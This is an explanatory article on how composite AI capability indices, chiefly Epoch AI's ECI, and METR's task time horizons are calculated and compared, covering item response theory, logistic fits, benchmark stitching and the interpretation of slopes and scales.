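# Composite capability indices and task time horizons as measures of AI progress

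## What the two kinds of score measure

People commonly use two kinds of score to track AI progress over years. A composite index combines a model's results on many tests into one number. A time horizon is the length of task a model can manage, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do it. The two use different tests and units, but people cite both in arguments about how fast AI systems are improving and where the trend leads.

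Four organisations produce the best-known examples. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calculates an internal version, the AECI. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the AECI follows Epoch AI's method, adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks, and has appeared in the company's system cards (the technical documents released with new models) since Claude Mythos Preview. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. METR, a non-profit research organisation, introduced its time horizon in March 2025.

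### Why one benchmark cannot show the trend

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that allows different AI models to be compared. WinoGrande, from 2019, consists of short sentences in which the model must work out which of two things a missing word refers to. FrontierMath, released several years later, consists of original, very hard mathematics problems. Both give a score between 0% and 100%.

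A benchmark score is informative only for models within a certain range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper that sets out the method behind the ECI, gives an example from each end of that range. OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. OpenAI's much later models o1 and o3 would probably both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, although o3 is stronger. The second example shows saturation, where the best models score so near the top of a benchmark that it no longer separates them. The top can be below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes, and the bottom can be above 0%, since blind guessing earns about 25% on questions with four options.

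Benchmarks saturate quickly, usually within one to three years according to Epoch AI, and some within months according to Ho and colleagues. Test designers respond with harder tests, which they sometimes build by screening questions against current models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, notes that the makers of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam filtered their questions against the best language models of the day. Scores on such tests start low partly because of this filtering.

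Years of benchmarking have therefore produced many separate records, each covering a brief stretch of progress. No benchmark gives useful scores for both GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. Before a common scale existed, people could judge progress between the two only by estimating informally how hard the newest tests were.

### The logistic curve and the logit

Another problem with percentage scores is that the same gain means different things at different points on the scale. Going from 50% to 53% removes 6% of a model's errors, while going from 95% to 98% removes 60%.

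Statisticians handle this with the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number *x*, however large or small, into a proportion *p* between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The curve is nearly flat at the bottom and top and steepest at 50%. Its inverse gives the logit of a score *p*, *x* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success.

| Score | Odds of success to failure | Logit |
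|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 2 |
| 95% | 20 to 1 | 3 |
| 98% | 55 to 1 | 4 |

Each row is one logit above the last, but the gain in score shrinks from 23 points to 3. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the last gain is three questions, which a few lucky guesses or wrong entries in the answer key would hide. A saturated test is therefore of little use, because real differences in ability produce score differences smaller than the noise.

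The forum essay *General capability* makes the same steps more concrete. Suppose two people have an even chance of scoring higher on a maths test. If one of them improves until their chance is 73%, that person is one unit of mathematical ability ahead, and at 88% they are two units ahead.

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, which is the ability level at which a model's expected score is 50%, and in slope, which is how fast the expected score rises as ability passes that level. Epoch AI explains that when the slope is steep, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark will saturate soon, while a benchmark with a shallow slope separates models over a wider range of ability.

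### Item response theory

The problem of comparing people who took different tests is much older than AI. If one student gets 80% on an easy exam and another gets 60% on a hard one, the percentages alone do not show which student is better. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that address this problem by estimating test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, on one scale. Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld worked on it independently in the 1950s and 1960s, and graduate admission tests such as the GRE now rely on it.

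A question is hard if only strong candidates answer it correctly, and a candidate is strong if they answer hard questions correctly, so difficulty and ability have to be estimated together. With enough answers, a computer can search for the abilities and difficulties that, put through the logistic curve, best reproduce the actual pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, due to Rasch, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal.

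The "ability" in such a model is latent, meaning that the analyst infers it from scores and cannot observe it directly. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory*, an introduction for health researchers, lists the assumptions this inference needs. More ability must always mean a better chance of success, one dominant trait must drive the answers, and once ability is fixed, success on one question must not affect success on another. The assumption of one dominant trait fits AI models least well, since some are good at code and poor at reading images. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity.

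Researchers applied the theory to AI some years before the current indices appeared. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) treats a task, such as a video game, as the question and an AI system as the examinee. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) argues for this approach by comparing test scores to thermometer readings. People accept the height of the mercury as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. There is no comparable understanding of how a model's ability relates to its score, so when one model gets 86% on a test of general knowledge and another gets 84%, the gap could reflect the choice of questions or noise. IRT and similar statistical models are meant to describe that relationship.

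IRT can also join many short records into one long one, a process called stitching. According to Epoch AI, the theory was originally meant for comparing students who had taken exams of different difficulty. If some models took both an old benchmark and a newer one, their results show how much harder the newer one is, which puts all models that took either one on the same scale.

### What a horizon and an index stand for

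METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates that the model succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is shorter.

A composite index is a single number for each model, calculated from its scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI and Anthropic treat this number as a latent ability and infer it using a logistic curve for each benchmark. Artificial Analysis publishes a basket index, a weighted average of scores on a chosen list of tests.

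The time horizon is popular because it is expressed in units of time, but this also makes it easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI system can work alone, and that AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. An AI system's 50% success rate at its horizon is also an average over tasks that differ a good deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded at every attempt on about a third, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

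The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia, which takes a person a minute, to projects such as making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, which takes eight hours. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any two hours of office work.

The ECI has no such unit. Epoch AI arbitrarily set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it makes no sense to call a model with 150 points "15% better" than one with 130, because the scale's zero is also arbitrary. *General capability* disputes that equal gains are equally impressive. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the move from 85 to 100 is not really the same increment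 of intelligence as the move from 115 to 130, and argues that the spacing of ECI values likewise comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. The objection has merit, though it matters more for interpreting the size of a gap than for telling which of two models is ahead.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe a trade-off between the two kinds of score. METR ties ability to human time, a quantity outside the test, which makes its scores easy to picture. Epoch AI's index has no such outside reference, so it is harder to interpret, but it can draw on many benchmarks, including the great majority for which nobody has timed humans.

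### Logarithmic and linear axes

Charts of the time horizon usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, so every doubling takes up the same space, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two. Charts of the ECI have a linear axis, on which equal distances represent equal differences in score.

Both methods use a logistic curve. In the ECI, the curve depends on the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty. In METR's method, it depends on the gap between the logarithm of the model's horizon and the logarithm of the time people need for the task, so the logarithm of the horizon plays the same role as ability in the ECI.

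An invented example shows what follows. Suppose that a developer releases a new model every six months, and that the horizons of five successive models are 15, 30, 60, 120 and 240 minutes. On a linear axis the points form a curve that bends sharply upwards, with the early models squashed together at the bottom. On a logarithmic axis they form a straight line. Suppose further that the same five models have ECI scores of 130, 135, 140, 145 and 150. These form a straight line on a linear axis. One chart shows exponential growth and the other linear growth, but the models and their progress are the same. (The rate in the example, 5 points to a doubling, is roughly the one that Epoch AI observed when it launched the index.)

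Let *C* be the index score and *h* the time horizon, and suppose that ln *h* = *aC* + *b* for constants *a* and *b*. If *C* rises steadily by *g* points a year, then *h* doubles every ln 2 / (*ag*) years, so the doubling time is inversely proportional to *g*.

All this assumes that the index is linear in the logarithm of the horizon. This need not be true, and one has to check it on models that have both scores. Neither method builds in a linear trend over time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizons are estimated without using release dates, and Ho and colleagues also fit their scale without them. Any trend that appears when the scores are plotted by release date is therefore a pattern in the data.

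### Comparing the two scales

The usual check is to plot the index against the logarithm of the horizon, with one point per model, draw the best-fitting line, and report R², the share of the variation in one measure that the line accounts for. R² is 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when the line does no better than guessing the average for every model. An R² of 0.9 means that the line's squared errors add up to a tenth of those from guessing the average. On models that were not used to fit the line, R² can fall below 0, which means that guessing the average would have been more accurate.

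A high R² is easy to overinterpret. Ho and colleagues, looking at a case with about ten models, warn that very high values are much easier to get with few data points. Any two quantities that both rise year after year will also produce a high R², even if they have little else in common.

Anyone relying on these measures needs to know whether a change of pace on one also appears on the other. They also need to know how to use a score on one scale to estimate a score on the other, and how close such estimates come when METR later measures the same models. Finally, they need to know which measure remains useful when models saturate its tests or its makers change them. A time horizon depends on one suite of timed tasks, which has to include tasks too long for the best models. An index's makers can add a harder benchmark when models saturate an old one, but they then have to show that the new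 scores still mean what the old ones did.

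## How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

Epoch AI fits the ECI to a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are empty because nobody has run that model on that benchmark. Epoch AI chooses one number per model and two per benchmark that together best reproduce the available scores. Each model's number, after a change of scale, is its ECI.

### The formula

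Ho and colleagues connect these numbers to a score with one equation:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*))

Here *m* is a model, *b* is a benchmark, and the score is the share of the benchmark that the model gets right, from 0 to 1. *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, *α_b* is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic curve. When capability equals difficulty, the bracket is 0 and the expected score is 50%.

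Each model has a single *C* for all benchmarks. As long as the slopes are positive, a model with a higher *C* therefore has a higher expected score on every benchmark, whether it tests code, maths or pictures.

Ho and colleagues arrive at the logistic curve by starting from a simpler one, in which a model's score rises in a straight line with its capability but stays at 0% when the benchmark is too hard and at 100% when it is too easy. In reality the corners are probably rounded, as they are in the logistic curve. They add that benchmark scores generally follow an S-shaped curve over time and as developers use more computing power.

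The slope depends on how much a benchmark's questions differ in difficulty. If they were all equally hard, models would start to solve them at about the same level of capability, and the average score would rise steeply there. If the benchmark mixes easy questions with very hard ones, the average rises more slowly as capability increases.

### Placing a model on a test it never took

An invented example shows how stitching works. Benchmark A has difficulty 0 and slope 1. Benchmark B has slope 1 and an unknown difficulty.

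| | Score on A | Score on B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| Model 2 | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Model 3 | not tested | 73% | 3 |

Model 1 scores 73% on benchmark A, a logit of 1, and Model 2 scores 88%, a logit of 2, so their capabilities are 1 and 2. Model 2 scores 50% on benchmark B. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so B's difficulty is 2. Model 3 scores 73% on B, which puts its capability one unit above B's difficulty, at 3. Model 3 was not tested on A, but the formula predicts a score of about 95%.

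The example took B's slope as known. Estimating the slope as well requires a second model that has taken both tests. If Model 1 had also taken B and scored 27%, one unit of capability would correspond to one logit on B, and the slope would be 1, as assumed. If it had scored 12%, one unit would correspond to two logits, and the slope would be 2. Model 3, with its 73%, would then be only half a unit above B, at 2.5.

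A model's real scores don't all imply the same capability. Suppose Model 4 scores 73% on A, which implies a capability of 1, and 50% on B, which implies a capability of 2. If the two benchmarks keep their difficulties and slopes, the capability that minimizes the sum of the squared errors is about 1.75, where the expected scores are 85% on A and 44% on B. The estimate is closer to 2 because B's curve is steep around 50%, so a small change in capability changes the expected score a lot. A's curve is flatter around 85%, so an error on A affects the estimate less. In this sense, the index gives more weight to the benchmarks "that carry the most signal", as Epoch AI puts it.

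The actual data have the same structure as the example. They are scores that Epoch AI published from an early version of the index, covering three maths benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath.

| Model | ECI in that version | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 100.6 | 21% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 115.6 | 82% | 3% | – |
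| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| o1-mini (high) | 136.8 | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini (high) | 144.1 | – | 87% | 20% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 149.6 | – | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K separates the older models, OTIS Mock AIME separates the models that saturate GSM8K, and FrontierMath separates stronger models still. But these benchmarks are poorly linked. The models tested on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME did very well on the first and scored almost zero on the second, so their scores show that the competition problems are harder but not by how much. With only these three benchmarks, the estimated distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be very uncertain, so the other benchmarks in the index are needed to make it more precise.

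### The data in the paper

Ho and colleagues fitted their statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. About four in five of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score.

Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up: FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). It collected the remaining scores from external sources, which generally did not share a common set-up. If a model had scores under several settings, Epoch used the best one. It excluded results from agent software built specially for one benchmark, such as the many on SWE-bench Verified. Such systems rarely appear on other benchmarks, so their scores do little to link benchmarks together, and including them would exaggerate the general ability of the underlying model.

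They also dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A looser threshold gave similar capability estimates overall, but more models had oddly high or low ones. The main analysis uses only data from 2023 onwards, because the few earlier models have about 100 scores between them.

Developers may publish their best results and omit the rest. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that this would bias the index if it relied on developers' reports alone, so it adds its own test runs and independent leaderboards, which report a model's score whether or not it is favorable. It leaves out rankings that have no natural 0% and 100%, such as WebDev Arena, because the formula needs a proportion.

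### Least squares

Ho and colleagues fit the formula by numerically searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of squared differences between the expected and observed scores in the filled cells. The search starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and usually takes a few seconds.

They add a small penalty for large values, a technique called regularization. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out the full expression that the public index used under its earlier method:

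sum of squared misses + 0.1 / (*M* + 2*B* − 2) × (sum of all *α*² + sum of all *D*² + sum of all *C*²)

With *M* models and *B* benchmarks, the fit has one unknown per model and two per benchmark. The anchoring described below removes two of these, leaving *M* + 2*B* − 2 free quantities. The paper's 179 models and 38 benchmarks give 253 free quantities, with about five scores for each.

The penalty is small. GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65 on the paper's scale, adds about 0.003 to it, as much as a five-percentage-point error in one predicted score. Epoch AI says the penalty makes the fit more efficient. It is also needed if a model gets full marks on everything, because the logistic curve would approach those marks only as the model's capability went to infinity, and the search would never settle.

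Ho and colleagues think the fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, even with the penalty. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a wide range of difficulties would produce nearly the same scores.

### What the scores cannot settle

Even perfect data would not fully determine the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. In the invented example, the models are at 1, 2 and 3, the benchmarks are at 0 and 2, and both slopes are 1. Multiplying every position by 10 and dividing both slopes by 10 moves the models to 10, 20 and 30 and the benchmarks to 0 and 20, but leaves every expected score unchanged. Adding 100 to every position also leaves the scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty.

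The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, where people set them by choosing two fixed points such as the freezing and boiling of water. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so a capability of 2 means two logits above the level at which a model would score 50% on WinoGrande. They tried other benchmarks as the anchor, and the estimates barely changed. Without the penalty, the choice of anchor could not affect models' relative positions, because it would only change the zero point and unit.

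The public index instead uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as its two fixed points, set 20 points apart. In the paper's table, these models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit in the paper equals roughly 24 ECI points. Slopes shrink by the same factor, so a slope of 1 in the paper becomes about 0.04.

### How well the formula fits

The formula reproduces the scores fairly well. Across the whole dataset, its R² is 0.86 and its mean squared error is 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical error of about ten percentage points. That is large compared with the differences developers advertise on a single benchmark, so the index needs several scores per model.

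The fit is better for benchmarks with more scores. The average R² is 0.71 among benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 among those with more than 40. Cybench, a cybersecurity test, provides little information for the fit because most models score close to the bottom, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 has few scores.

Some prediction errors differ systematically by developer. On GeoBench, a test with images, Google's Gemini models score higher than expected and several Claude models score lower. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower than expected and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. The formula cannot represent this difference because it gives each model only one capability value.

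They also tested whether the curve's shape matters by replacing the logistic curve with a clipped-linear one, which has straight lines and sharp corners. The clipped-linear model had an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic, while AIC and BIC slightly favoured the logistic. These differences are too small to favour either shape, which suggests that the capability estimates do not depend on the curve's exact form. The evidence is weaker for models that score near the bottom or top of a test, where both curves are flat or nearly flat.

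### From the paper to the present index

The public index keeps the formula, but Epoch AI has since changed how it fits it.

| | Ho and colleagues' paper | Present public index |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 38 | 41 |
| Method | Least squares with a small penalty | Bayesian |
| Size of errors | A miss of 3 points counts the same everywhere | Noise varies by benchmark and shrinks towards 0% and 100% |
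| Fixed points | WinoGrande: difficulty 0, slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 |
| Entry rule for models | Scores on at least 4 benchmarks | At least 4 scores between 10% and 90% |
| Uncertainty | Shift that raises the total error by 5% | 90% credible interval |

The count of 41 comes from Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index.

A Bayesian fit produces a large collection of sets of numbers, rather than the single best set that least squares produces. Sets that are more plausible given the scores appear more often in the collection. For each model, Epoch AI reports the average capability over the collection and a 90% credible interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Before taking any scores into account, the method treats every capability and difficulty across a very wide range as equally likely. It uses no information about who developed a model or how much computing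 power they used.

Epoch AI treats noise in a new way, giving each benchmark its own noise level, σ_b, which it learns from the data. It sets the standard deviation of a score around its expected value μ to 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)). If σ_b is 0.1, a model's score will typically land within 10 percentage points of an expected 50%, 6 points of an expected 90%, and 2 points of an expected 99%. A 3-point miss therefore counts for more at 95% than at 50%, which matches the argument about logits in the previous section. Least squares would penalize both misses equally. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% do not fit this scheme, so Epoch AI first moves them to 0.1% and 99.9%.

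The stricter entry rule follows from the same concern. Under the paper's rule, a model could qualify with four scores close to 100%, which would show only that it was more capable than four easy tests required. The current rule requires four scores in the informative middle range, although a qualifying model keeps its other scores.

During fitting, Epoch AI sets the scale by making the difficulties sum to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1. It then converts each set in the collection to the public scale separately, so the two anchor models' scores have no uncertainty, and any other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

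Some intervals in Epoch AI's table of scores are much wider than others. GPT-5.1, which was released shortly after GPT-5 and is very close to it, scores 149.6, with an interval from 148.6 to 150.8. Llama 2-7B, an old model far below both anchors, scores 98.4, with an interval from 89.3 to 105.2. The interval for one obscure 2023 chatbot runs from 33 to 72. At the top of the table, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score between 161 and 162, so these four cannot be reliably ranked from the data.

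Scores also move between fits, because Epoch AI estimates everything jointly and new results for one model can shift the scores of others. OpenAI's o3 rose from about 144 in the early version of the index to 147 in the present one, which halves its distance to GPT-5. New data and the new method both contributed to shifts like this one, and the published figures do not separate their effects. Anyone comparing ECI scores should take them from the same edition.

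### What a slope means in points

Epoch AI illustrates slopes with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

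A model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. The logits of 20% and 80% are −1.39 and 1.39, a difference of 2.77. Dividing that by 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI gives 35 and 13.

ARC-AGI is therefore better for comparing models with an ECI near 145. But a model at 125 would score about 1% on it and a model at 165 about 98%, so a few more points of ECI at either level would barely change the score. On WeirdML, the same two models would score about 16% and 83%.

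### Versions for maths, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for maths and software engineering. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that domain alone, still using the older least-squares method. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in the domain. If a model has a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, its maths scores are what one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160, and its other scores are weaker.

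These domain indices cannot show whether AI is improving faster at maths than at software. If models improved faster at maths, they would pass hard maths tests at a modest level of general capability, and the general fit would estimate those tests to be easier than it otherwise would. Epoch AI uses these difficulties to calculate the Math ECI, so the score would not reflect the faster improvement. The domain scores can still show that one developer's models are relatively strong in maths, or that a single model has made a jump.

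The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the pool, fits the whole pool again by least squares, and then proceeds as for the other domains. Some models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which introduced the cyber index, shows how much judgement goes into the scores before fitting. ExploitGym asks models to turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks of a particular kind. Its makers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow such an attack, so Epoch AI treats 65% as full marks. A model that succeeds on 292 flaws therefore has its score raised from 33% to 50%. For CyberGym, Epoch AI sets the ceiling at 95% because about one flaw in twenty lacks a specific enough description, and it suspects the true ceiling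 is lower. Without such corrections, the formula would treat a ceiling in the test as a limit in the models. Epoch AI reports that the ExploitGym correction makes little difference to its results as long as the ceiling is at least 50%.

### Averages in place of single questions

The ECI is fitted to each model's average score on each benchmark, rather than to its answers to individual questions as in textbook item response theory. For example, MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, contributes one number per model. Ho and colleagues used averages because many benchmarks have no published question-by-question results, and they wanted to cover the widest possible range of subjects and difficulties.

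They acknowledge that splitting a benchmark changes its weight in the fit. If somebody divides a benchmark at random into two halves of similar difficulty and enters them separately, it gets roughly double the weight, even though the questions and answers are the same. In the invented example, Model 4 scored 73% on A and 50% on B, and its best estimate was 1.75. If B becomes two benchmarks and Model 4 gets 50% on each, the estimate rises to about 1.87 without any new information about the model. A fit to single questions would not have this problem, because splitting a benchmark does not change the set of questions.

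A benchmark with 40 tasks and one with 16,000 questions each supply a single score, and least squares gives the two scores equal weight. The Bayesian version partly corrects this because it can estimate how noisy each benchmark is and give noisier ones less weight. But it counts two halves of a benchmark as separate evidence, so splitting a benchmark still increases its influence.

Fitting the index requires deciding what counts as one benchmark. In the cyber index, Epoch AI enters each of the four difficulty tiers of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges as a separate benchmark. This is more defensible than a random split, since tiers of different difficulty are informative about different models, but it also means that one institute's tests count as four benchmarks in the fit. For ExploitBench, Epoch AI considered entering each of the 41 flaws separately but decided to use the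 average.

Ho and colleagues see using question-level results from many good benchmarks as a promising next step. Earlier studies applied item response theory to AI models' results on individual questions. For example, *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) did so to evaluate language models with fewer questions. According to Ho and colleagues, these studies covered too few benchmarks and too narrow a range of difficulty to produce a long record of progress.

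According to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company. The internal and public benchmarks overlap little, so AECI and ECI scores for the same model are not directly comparable.

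## How a time horizon is fitted, and how it resembles the index

METR calculates a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, having the model attempt the same tasks several times, and fitting an S-shaped curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. Epoch AI uses the same kind of curve for the ECI, but infers the difficulty of tasks from models' scores instead of measuring how long they take people.

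### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues drew their 170 tasks from three sources. SWAA, a set of single-step questions that METR wrote for the study, supplied 66 tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, supplied 97, which take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that METR counts as eight hours each.

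The people were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. On HCAST they worked in the same computing environment as the models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because it predicts the models' results better. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human time. On RE-Bench, people worked for about eight hours to get the best score they could, and their average score became the pass mark for models.

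Some of these choices make the times too short and others make them too long. METR ignores failed attempts, and on the longer tasks people often failed more than half the time, so Kwa and colleagues expect those tasks to be harder than their ratings suggest. But METR also says its times probably exceed what an expert would need in their day-to-day job, because the people it hires know little about the project. In a small trial on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

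Kwa and colleagues also applied the formula they use for models to their human testers. The testers could be paid for up to eight hours per task, but their "human time horizon" was about an hour and a half. The researchers attribute this to the pay scheme, which rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to an easier task, and advise against comparing this figure with a model's horizon.

### The formula

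A model attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Many tasks belong to families, such as crosswords of different sizes, and a model that solves one often solves the others. METR therefore gives each task a weight of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR then fits this curve to the results:

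*p*(*m*, *t*) = σ(*β_m*(ln *h_m* − ln *t*))

Here *p* is the probability that model *m* succeeds on a task that takes people time *t*, and σ is the logistic curve. Each model has two unknowns, its 50% horizon *h_m* and its slope *β_m*, which determines how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h_m*, the bracket is 0 and the probability is 50%. The fitted values of *h_m* and *β_m* are those that make the observed successes and failures most probable. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the fit on thousands of random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

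The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*, in a formula that METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out:

horizon at *p* = *h_m* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*β_m*)

For 80%, the fraction is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. METR does not fit the 80% horizon separately, so any error in the slope affects it directly.

### Why the two horizons can differ tenfold

On METR's first task suite, TH1.0, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 10.7. In the formula, this ratio equals 4^(1/*β*). Taking logarithms gives 1/*β* = ln 10.7 / ln 4 = 2.37 / 1.39 = 1.71, so the slope *β* is about 0.58.

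Raising a model's predicted success rate from 50% to 80% takes an increase of 1.39 logits. With a slope of 1, shortening the task by 1 unit on the natural-log scale adds one logit, so the task must be 1.39 units shorter, or a quarter as long. With a slope of 0.58, it must be 2.37 units shorter, or less than a tenth as long. The table compares the fitted curve with one that has the same 50% horizon and a slope of 1.

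| Length of task for a person | Success rate, slope 0.58 | Success rate, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99.7% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 83% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 71% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 23% |

Opus 4.5's slope was unusually shallow. The models that Kwa and colleagues measured had 50% horizons four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, which implies slopes between about 0.8 and 1. Until March 2026, METR's fit also included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every model's curve slightly shallower.

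Failures on easy tasks also flatten the curve. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there count heavily against it, and the fitted slope is shallower. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by replacing its results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the change only improved its results.

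A shallow slope may also be explained by how models fail. Toby Ord had suggested, as a starting assumption, that a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate throughout a task. Its chance of success on a task of length *t* would then be e^(−*rt*), where *r* is that rate, and the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 2 divided by ln 1.25), well below the ratio for Opus 4.5. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall over time, and Ord accepts this analysis as evidence against a constant rate. If the rate falls, a model that has got through the start of a task is less likely to fail later. But the overall curve would look the same if the rate were constant on each task and tasks of equal length differed in difficulty, so its shape alone cannot show that models become more reliable as they go. When METR tested the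 alternatives on task families left out of the fit, the Weibull and logistic curves did about equally well.

### An item response model with the difficulties fixed in advance

METR's formula is the same as the one used for the ECI, except for the letters. METR and Epoch AI set the difficulties differently, and METR fits a slope for each model, while Epoch AI fits one for each benchmark.

| | Epoch Capabilities Index | Time horizon |
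|---|---|---|
| Strength of a model | Capability *C_m* | ln *h_m* |
| Difficulty | One number per benchmark, inferred from models' scores | ln *t* for each task, taken from human times |
| Slope | One per benchmark | One per model |
| Data | Average score on each benchmark | Successes and failures on each task |

Fixing the difficulties reduces the number of unknowns. A standard item response model for the 170 tasks and 16 models in METR's paper would have about 350, two for each task and one for each model, while METR's has 32. METR's method also fits each model separately, so a new release cannot change the horizons of older models, whereas new results can shift every score in the ECI. Its results are already in minutes or hours. Kwa and colleagues give all three as reasons for their choice.

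However, the fit cannot correct a wrong difficulty rating. If METR rates a task at six hours when it takes two, every model that solves it will look better than it should, and no amount of data from models will change the rating. In the ECI, models' scores would show that the test is easier than it looked.

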